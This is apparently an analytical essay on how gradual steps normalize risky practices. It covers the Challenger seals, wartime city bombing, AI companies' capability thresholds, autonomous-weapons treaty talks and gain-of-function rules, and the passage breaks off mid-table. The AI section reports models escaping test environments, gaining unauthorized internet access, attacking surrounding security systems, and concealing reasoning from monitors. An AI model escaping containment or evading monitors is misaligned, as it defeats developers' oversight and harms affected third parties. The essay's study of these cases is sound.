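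## How do small steps escape condemnation?

People tend to compare each step with the one before, so they can watch an activity closely and never object if each step is only slightly worse. Normalization is the process by which a practice once thought unacceptable becomes ordinary through repetition or small steps. Whoever wants to take the next step can point out that nobody minded the last one. Someone who objects to the ninth step has to explain why the eighth was fine, and can't be sure that anyone else will object at the same point.

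### Burnt seals on the space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one booster rocket. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examines how NASA had come to fly with seals that its engineers knew were getting damaged.

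In the original design, hot gas was never supposed to burn the seals. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had burnt into one of them. They investigated, decided the seal still had plenty of margin, and recommended flying again. When the damage recurred, they again analysed it and formally accepted it. By 1985 they were finding damage after most flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that officials had claimed "a safety factor of three", because the burns were only a third as deep as it would take to make a seal fail. He answered that the seals were not designed to burn at all, so any burning was a sign that something was wrong.

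Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that by following them they had approved a little more damage each time. She had started from the usual explanation, that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did object. The forecast was much colder than for any earlier flight, and they recommended waiting until it was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Lawrence Mulloy, a NASA manager, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. By the standards of the programme Mulloy had a point, since Thiokol had approved the earlier flights and had never proposed such a limit. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, blamed the managers for the disaster.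 This fits Vaughan's account, because the earlier approvals had given the managers their best argument. People condemned the decision to launch only after seven people had died, and the approvals that led up to it had embarrassed nobody.

### Auditors, bribes and coins in a jar

Testing whether gradual change makes people more tolerant requires comparing it with abrupt change, which a single disaster doesn't allow. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman made this comparison in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009). Their volunteers acted as auditors, approving or rejecting other people's estimates of how much money was in a jar of coins. They earned more by approving high estimates but risked a penalty if an estimate was too far off. For some volunteers the estimates rose gradually over many rounds, while for others they jumped to the inflated level all at once. Across four experiments, volunteers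 were more likely to approve inflated estimates that had grown slowly, partly because they failed to notice the change.

This evidence needs some caution because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies the misconduct, and the 2009 paper was not one of the four, but the finding would be more reliable if it rested on other researchers' work.

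Other researchers have found the opposite effect on people's own conduct. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Nils Köbis and colleagues had people play a game in which they could bribe an official. In four experiments, players were more likely to choose serious corruption when it was available immediately than when they had started with a milder form. So small steps may make people more tolerant of others' misconduct, but may not be how people usually begin their own. The effect on tolerance matters more for stigma, which depends on what an audience will accept.

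### From leaflets to firestorms

On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the governments at war not to bomb civilians. Britain and France agreed. Hitler also agreed, though his aircraft were already bombing Polish towns. For months British bombers over Germany mostly dropped leaflets. In May 1940, after the Germans bombed Rotterdam, the British cabinet allowed attacks on industrial targets in the Ruhr. In December British crews set out to burn the centre of Mannheim in reply to German raids on British cities. An official study in August 1941 found that only about one in three crews who believed they had hit their targets had dropped their bombs within five miles of them.

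The British government knew its bombing was inaccurate but continued it, and in February 1942 told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. In July 1943 British raids started a firestorm in Hamburg, and that week's bombing killed about 37,000 people. By the time the Americans burnt Tokyo and then dropped atomic bombs, attacking a whole city was an established method of war, which helps explain why so few leaders saw Hiroshima as a departure.

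Each of these decisions extended the idea of a military target a little, from a factory to the district around it and then to the people who worked there. The same governments did not use gas in Europe during those years. They could keep widening the definition of a military target, but they could not stretch the limit on gas in the same way. The comparison is not quite fair, because for much of the war bombing was almost the only way Britain could attack Germany, and nobody depended on gas to that extent.

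The public noticed at least some of the escalation. Leaders argued over the steps, and they were retaliating as well as getting used to bombing. Ministers kept telling Parliament that the targets were military, which they would hardly have done if they thought nobody minded. George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, condemned the raids in the House of Lords in February 1944 but persuaded very few. In March 1945 Churchill drafted a memorandum questioning the bombing of German cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror", then withdrew it and replaced it with a milder version.

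### When people become stricter

Small steps don't always lead to tolerance. David Levari and colleagues, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), showed people hundreds of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked them to say which were blue. The researchers then cut the share of blue dots from half to 6 per cent. People began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about the effect or paid them to resist it. In another experiment, volunteers judged proposals for scientific studies. As unethical proposals became rare, the volunteers began to reject ones that they would have accepted at the start.

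If people outside the laboratory also widen their idea of what is wrong as the condemned thing becomes rare, then a norm gets stricter as it succeeds. That fits the campaigns against nuclear weapons, whose opponents went from opposing bombs that destroy cities to opposing even harmless peaceful explosions. But the effect would not apply to city bombing, which grew more common from 1940 to 1945, because an audience that sees more of something each month has no reason to widen its idea of what is wrong.

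Even a practice that is everywhere can become shameful. For centuries Chinese families bound their daughters' feet so that the girls could marry well. In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, 99 per cent of girls had bound feet in 1889 and 94 per cent in 1899, but virtually none did in 1919. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, who compiled these figures in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), gives much of the credit to associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Because families made the promise together, none had to give up the practice alone. Area bombing also lost its respectability, though this took more than thirty years. In 1977 a protocol to the Geneva Conventions banned attacks that treat separate military targets in a city as if they were one, but the United States never ratified it.

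### What "Critical" was supposed to mean

Several AI companies have tried to guard against drift by writing down their limits before they reach them. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government has said in advance that extra measures are required. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks that set such thresholds. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace part of the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines, which hold that some risks call for prohibition and not just careful management. The companies' thresholds mostly call for careful management, specifying which safeguards the developer should add before going further.

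OpenAI adopted its first framework on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the fullest statement of its limits. A model rated "High" in cybersecurity needs safeguards before release. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has set a standard for the safeguards and security such a model needs.

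Because of the word "until," OpenAI has to stop only while it lacks that standard, and the framework doesn't forbid it to build or sell a Critical model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI also wrote that it had no such model yet and expected to update the framework before it did. Another clause lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. The clause is sensible for a single firm, but it also lets one company lower its standards because of another's lapse.

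### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for a different model, Astra. OpenAI tightened security and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Read strictly, its framework called for halting all development of Astra until a Critical standard existed, but one could argue that OpenAI had not yet rated the model Critical and was specifying the controls as it went. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of cyber concerns, and also reported that OpenAI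 would eventually release it.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. The company also promised to revise its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

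The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The revision OpenAI had expected to make before it had a Critical model was not ready. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that it was still working on a framework to codify this.

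By then OpenAI had paused again, halting training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline had gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. The procedure announced in August had told staff to pause if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

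Anthropic has held back too. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. In September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had become the second leading laboratory to disclose a temporary pause in some advanced training. These are real acts of restraint, since no law required them and they delayed products that customers wanted. But the companies said they were responding to danger, not disgrace, so these cases are poor evidence of stigma. The restraint was also brief. In June, two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

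### Learning or normalization?

OpenAI has a good case that it was learning. In tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. Monitoring used roughly a fifth as much compute as the inference being monitored, which suggests it was not just for show. OpenAI also stopped its most valuable training twice in two months, which a company that was only drifting would not have done.

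However, NASA also tested, analysed and improved its seals between flights, so new safety measures don't rule out normalization. A company's choice of comparison for its new model is more revealing. Five of the seven main points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, compare Astra with Sol. Astra does better on four of them but worse on the fifth, because it is more able to control the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read and less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI disclosed this, called the trend serious, and released the model. The company argues that Astra misbehaves less than Sol in the first place, and that the evasion appeared mainly when testers asked for it. This is reasonable, but like the argument about the safety factor of three, it justifies a known weakening of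 a safeguard because the remaining margin looks adequate.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that each generation of AI that companies release without catastrophe raises the level of risk people treat as normal, and makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. The argument is based on earlier disasters, not measurement. A run of safe releases is also some evidence of safety, as were the space shuttle's 24 flights before Challenger was lost. But this evidence is weakest for models that can do things their predecessors could not.

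Who decides that the margin is adequate also matters. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper mainly about military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to society. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, who held that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and elected governments and regulators should decide how much of it is acceptable. OpenAI invited government agencies and outside organisations to test Astra, but it wrote and applied the definition of Critical itself, and its own leaders decided that the safeguards were enough.

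OpenAI learned how to contain its models, and its practices are stricter than they were in July. But the meaning of "Critical" changed for anyone who had read the 2025 framework as a promise to stop. The framework paired the word with an instruction to halt development, yet within a month of the first warning it described a product on sale. Crossing the threshold brought OpenAI hardly any disgrace, whereas the escape in July, a definite event with a victim, brought immediate scrutiny. OpenAI has since rated a second model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical, so anyone who objects to a third will have to explain why it is worse than the first two.

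## Why has the campaign against autonomous weapons not won an agreed line?

OpenAI could decide for itself what "Critical" meant, but governments that want to restrict autonomous weapons have to agree on a definition with one another. These weapons choose and attack targets without a person's decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of activist groups, has pressed governments for a treaty since 2013. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular arms such as incendiaries, but they have still not agreed what a new treaty would forbid.

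### What counts as autonomous?

An attack involves travelling to an area, finding possible targets, selecting one and striking it. Armies can give any of these tasks to a machine, and they automated some of them long ago.

| System | Travels to the area | Finds targets | Selects one | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Soldiers place it | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Ship's crew | Machine | Machine | Machine |
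| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Drone that finishes its flight alone | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Machine |
| AI target list for crewed aircraft | Pilot | Machine | Machine proposes, officer approves | Pilot |

A landmine explodes under anything heavy enough, so it selects its victims, though crudely. The American Phalanx gun, which warships have carried since 1980, detects incoming missiles by radar and can shoot at them without waiting for the crew. Air defence batteries on land have similar modes. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy attacks enemy radars this way. In Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, some drones can complete an attack on a target the pilot has already marked.

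The last row describes programs like Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on each before approving a strike. The army disputed this account. Under most definitions Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approves the strike. Those definitions do include a gun that automatically shoots down missiles, which carry no people, though most people would find it much less disturbing.

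Governments define autonomous weapons differently. Since 2012, American doctrine has called a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes the Phalanx, but the doctrine exempts mines. It permits autonomous weapons as long as people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition but counts mines as a rudimentary example. In 2017, British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent", which no weapon then in service could do. China proposed five conditions in 2018, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A government with that definition could support a ban without giving anything up, while a broad definition covers weapons such as the Phalanx, which navies have relied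 on for decades.

### Two bans that succeeded

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compare the campaign with those that won treaties against blinding lasers and landmines. They look at how campaigners described each weapon, whom they recruited and where the negotiations took place.

Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. In the 1970s diplomats discussed blinding lasers as one of several "future weapons", and the subject seemed less urgent than napalm, which had already burnt people. Campaigners did better once they treated lasers separately. People had never seen a laser weapon in action, but they knew and dreaded blindness. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 and tried to persuade governments with medical evidence rather than publicly shaming them. The United States, which had opposed a ban, became a leading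 supporter.

In the remaining dispute, France and Germany wanted to ban blinding as a method of war, while Britain and the United States wanted to ban only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The narrower ban was adopted in 1995. Armies kept their other lasers, including ones that might blind someone by accident, so the stigma attached to weapons built to blind rather than to lasers in general.

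Landmines were harder to stigmatize because armies already owned millions of them and considered them legitimate defensive weapons. Campaigners collected figures from field hospitals, published photographs of people who had lost limbs, and counted the cost of clearing fields and caring for survivors. Studies they commissioned or cited suggested that mines rarely affected the outcome of a war. Talks under the Geneva convention produced only weak restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, under rules that gave a full vote only to supporters of a ban and allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and they had a treaty within fourteen months.

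The campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines each had a short message, a recognisable injury and a recognisable weapon. The laser campaign could also appeal to the established legal rule against unnecessary suffering, and the landmine campaign to the rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians.

### Why "killer robots" are not a category

Rosert and Sauer argue that the campaign against autonomous weapons copied earlier successful campaigns, although autonomous weapons share few features with the weapons those campaigns targeted. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. It comes in degrees, and the same drone may have more of it on one day than another, or more while searching than while attacking. Campaigners therefore can't point to one kind of object as the bad kind. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and it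 causes the same wounds.

In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu drones had pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel said the drones could attack without a link to an operator, but it didn't establish whether they were operating autonomously at the time or had killed anyone. The manufacturer said a person has to choose the target. The story made headlines around the world, but no government noticeably lost standing over it.

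The campaign's main legal argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, may also weaken as the machines improve. The name "killer robots" attracts attention, but it makes the problem sound like science fiction, which helps governments that call the discussion premature. Still, the campaign has had some success, since most governments at least say they support keeping people in control of weapons, and hardly anyone defends a "killer robot" by that name. But the stigma attaches to the term, and governments can avoid the term by defining it narrowly.

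Rosert and Sauer recommend replacing the ban with a positive duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, a phrase introduced by the British group Article 36. This duty would apply to any weapon, so diplomats would not have to decide which machines belong on a list. Rosert and Sauer also recommend relying less on the danger to civilians and more on human dignity, arguing that a machine that decides whether someone lives or dies treats that person as an object. Better sensors would not answer this objection, and they expect the public to react more strongly to it than to the argument about civilians.

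A duty to keep meaningful human control over weapons avoids the problem of defining an autonomous weapon, but "meaningful" is a matter of degree too. An officer who spends twenty seconds reviewing each name on a target list has some control, and governments would have to agree whether it is enough. Outsiders would find the degree of control harder to check than whether a mine exists. Sceptics can also question whether killing someone with an artillery shell respects their dignity any more than killing them with an autonomous weapon. The usual reply is that a person chose to fire the shell at that target, though the gunner may never have seen it.

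The dignity argument suggests a clearer boundary, between attacking people and attacking objects, since a gun that shoots at missiles violates nobody's dignity. In 2021 the ICRC urged governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with unpredictable ones, and to limit the rest by time, area and type of target. This would still allow the ships' guns, and it is simple enough for a campaign slogan. But objects often contain people, so a drone that hunts only tanks will still kill their crews.

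### The standard set by weapons in service

Armies are already deciding how much human control is enough while diplomats discuss the question. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that norms about autonomous weapons also come from the way armies design, test and use them. Engineers decide what to automate, and officers write procedures for supervising it. These procedures become routine, and whatever supervision they involve comes to seem appropriate. By the time diplomats try to define human control, there is already a working standard that no parliament or conference chose. This is a case of normalization, but here practice also supplies the definition of control that people would need in order to object.

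Bode and Tom Watts studied air defence and found that decades of automation had reduced operators from choosing targets to supervising a machine, often with too little time or understanding to question it. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the border of Kuwait and Iraq mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and according to the British inquiry their training had taught them to trust the system. A person was formally in control of the launch. If a treaty accepts such arrangements as meaningful human control, it will forbid very little.

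However, military practice doesn't always make a weapon acceptable. In the 1950s every American service planned to use small nuclear weapons, but the plans did not make their use normal. This may be because the army only rehearsed with those weapons, whereas warships do leave their guns in automatic mode. People may also have accepted automatic air defence on its merits, since missiles arrive too fast for anyone to deliberate. In that case, their acceptance need not extend to drones that hunt people. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armies have so far used drones that strike independently only in select instances. The argument of Bode, Huelss and Watts suggests that governments should act while such use is still limited.

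### Geneva, November 2026

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met on 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to launch negotiations there. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

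The conference decides by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, so delegates had to continue informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that, according to two EU diplomats interviewed by Politico, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

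The most detailed account of the drafting is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets to mark it as disputed. The alternatives included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol". On Friday a new draft offered a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions through the night. At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

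On 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The text does not specify whether the instrument will be binding. A group of government experts will work on it and report back in 2028, when any government can again block the result.

Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the members had agreed to begin two years of work on an international instrument. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he says the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows governments to regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. The change of wording gives some support to the hopeful view.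 Since 2023 the experts had been asked only to formulate elements of an instrument, and they now have to produce the instrument itself by a fixed date.

Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that governments serious about the problem will have to work outside the convention. The pessimists have the stronger case, since the new mandate's deadline is only for a report, and Russia and the United States accepted it only after everything committing them to a treaty had been removed from the text.

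### Military interest or a missing line?

The difficulty of defining autonomy did not directly affect what happened that week. Russia objected to the agenda and to the verb "negotiate", and it would probably have objected just as firmly if everyone had agreed on a definition. The governments that resisted include leading developers of the weapons, and in October the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. A simpler explanation for the delay is that powerful armies want these weapons and the rules let them refuse.

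The consensus rule alone doesn't explain why the campaign has not won an agreed line. Governments banned blinding lasers in the same convention, under the same rule, with Russia and the United States taking part. But those lasers were also easy to give up. Hardly any army had used them, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1989 to refrain from dangerous military activities that included their use. Blinding lasers had little military value and the line against them was clear, so the case can't show which mattered more.

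Landmines make it a little easier to separate the effect of an unclear definition from that of military interest. A clear line evidently doesn't stop governments that believe they need the weapon. Everyone knew what a landmine was, but the consensus forum still failed to ban it because major armies wanted to keep it. Military interest later weakened even the treaty that came out of the Canadian process, when Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia.

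The landmine ban's clear line let its supporters go ahead without the major armies, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. About 100 of the convention's 128 members (78 per cent) support binding rules, which is more than the two-thirds threshold used for the landmine treaty. Rosert and Sauer point out that the convention requires consensus only by custom, so members could even try to vote. In 2020 they thought it too early to leave the convention, because only 30 members supported a ban and no influential government was leading them. The number has grown since then, although support for binding rules is a weaker commitment than support for a ban. Countries that wanted rules still softened their position in the last hours of the conference because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

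Campaigners had a good reason to want the major powers in the talks, since a treaty without the main producers might change little on the battlefield. The nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, is a discouraging example. But the lack of an agreed line also makes it less attractive to leave the talks and negotiate a separate treaty. When the landmine campaigners did so, they had a clear demand, and any government that signed knew what it had to destroy. Many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to ban those that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest. That law already forbids the weapons in the first group, and each government would judge for itself which of its own weapons belonged in it.

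Military interest and the consensus rule therefore explain most of what happened in November. The lack of an agreed line better explains why Russia and the United States suffered so little for refusing. A government that lays landmines can expect critics to point to photographs of the victims and a treaty that condemns the weapon by name, but if it lets a drone choose its own target, it can say that an officer was supervising, and critics have no agreed standard for contradicting it.

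## Has gain-of-function research been stigmatized?

Gain-of-function research, like autonomous weapons, is hard to define because the term can cover so much. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. In its broad sense, gain-of-function research is any work that gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an old one, which biologists do all the time. The bacteria that make insulin for diabetics, for example, have gained a function, and few people object to them.

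In public debate, "gain-of-function research" usually refers to work on germs. Researchers alter an infectious agent so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts, hoping to learn how it might evolve and how to design vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Much of this work is routine. For example, some human viruses don't infect mice, so virologists adapt them to mice to test drugs, often without making them more dangerous to people. But a small number of experiments might produce a pathogen deadly and contagious enough to start a pandemic if it escaped.

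Critics of those few experiments complain that official definitions don't cover them, while many virologists complain that the definitions include harmless work. American officials showed in 2025 that both complaints can be true of the same rule.

### The bird flu experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had helped pay for both projects. Fouchier told a reporter that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. The New York Times titled its editorial on the research "An Engineered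 Doomsday".

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would pause gain-of-function work for 60 days to explain its benefits and give governments time to review the rules. The pause ended up lasting a year. A board that advises the American government had recommended publishing Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers with some details removed. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts that this compromise had failed by the spring, so the board had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all. It voted unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* and *Science* published them that year.

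The researchers ended their pause in January 2013. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government issued new rules for work on H5N1 and other dangerous agents a month later. The pause was real restraint because no law had required it, but the researchers never said the work was wrong, and they went back to it.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta admitted mishandling anthrax and bird flu samples. Critics of gain-of-function research renewed their lobbying, and in October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Scientific American that the pause was "a knee-jerk reaction". It halted 21 projects, though NIH later let 10 continue.

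The two sides could not agree even roughly on how dangerous the work was. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014, from general records of laboratory infections, that one year of such experiments in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that his laboratory's precautions made such records irrelevant, and calculated that its work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The lower of the critics' two figures is more than three million times higher than his, so a funding official with no strong view could hardly settle on an estimate in between.

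The first Trump administration lifted the pause in December 2017. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, was then supposed to weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous projects, but NIH decided which projects to send to it. Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, that the panel saw only a handful of projects and approved almost all of them unchanged.

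### Covid-19 and the argument over a word

Covid-19 first spread in Wuhan, a city with a laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses. The laboratory received some of its money from NIH through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity. Scientists have not settled where the virus came from. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. That June a World Health Organization expert group concluded that most of the available evidence favoured an animal source, and complained that China had withheld data. Even a laboratory accident would not necessarily implicate gain-of-function research, because a researcher could have caught a natural virus that the laboratory had collected from bats.

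In 2021 Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's institute for infectious diseases, of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci denied it, relying on the 2017 framework, which covered only germs likely to spread widely and cause serious illness in people. Discussing the same experiments before a House panel in 2024, Lawrence Tabak, another senior NIH official, said that whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research depended on the definition, and that in the generic sense it had.

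Whether an experiment counts as gain-of-function research can also depend on which virus the result is compared with. In 2022 researchers at Boston University reported on a hybrid of two Covid strains that killed 80 per cent of infected mice. The original strain killed every mouse, and Omicron, the other parent, killed none. The university insisted that this was not gain-of-function research, because the hybrid was less deadly than the original strain. Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron and said that the work obviously was gain-of-function research.

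According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the Biden administration's policy of May 2024 avoided the phrase "gain of function" because it was too vague, and referred instead to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". The policy would have sent more studies for special review, though it was narrower than an earlier proposal (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Lipsitch, who had criticised the old rules for years, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). It never took effect. Universities had prepared to apply it from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*).

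### Forty projects, half of them on tuberculosis

Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) condemned "dangerous gain-of-function research" and blamed the Biden administration for allowing it with too little oversight. NIH then told researchers that it would end such projects in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. The notice, which the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* quotes, took effect immediately.

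In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects, out of the roughly 50,000 grants it supports. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics, and a few involved antibodies and used no pathogen directly, according to a 2026 news report in *Science*. Hardly any involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has campaigned against gain-of-function research for years, told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu belonged on the list, and accused the officials in charge of virology grants of ignoring the order. Both supporters of a strict ban and opponents of any ban thought NIH had stopped the wrong work.

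The order required a permanent policy by September 2025. It came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026, as the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy forbids federal funding for an experiment that meets two conditions. The experiment must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
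- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it to resist drugs or avoid detection
- making it more stable or contagious
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- reviving an agent that has died out, such as the 1918 flu virus

The experiment must also be one that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A footnote adds that officials should weigh any contribution to new medicines.

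Adapting a virus to mice easily meets the first condition, since it changes the hosts the virus can infect. Government funding therefore depends on the second condition, which is a forecast. An independent body must review any project that researchers think might meet both. A project counts as having that potential when experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, objected in the *Science* report that scientists often do an experiment because they cannot predict the result. Lipsitch supports stricter rules, but he said "the error bars" on this one ran from too permissive to too restrictive (reprinted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

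The American line has moved repeatedly in twelve years:

| Rule | Work it covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Flu, SARS and MERS viruses made more harmful or contagious in mammals | No new federal funding |
| 2017 framework | Enhanced germs likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people | Review by an HHS panel, then possible funding |
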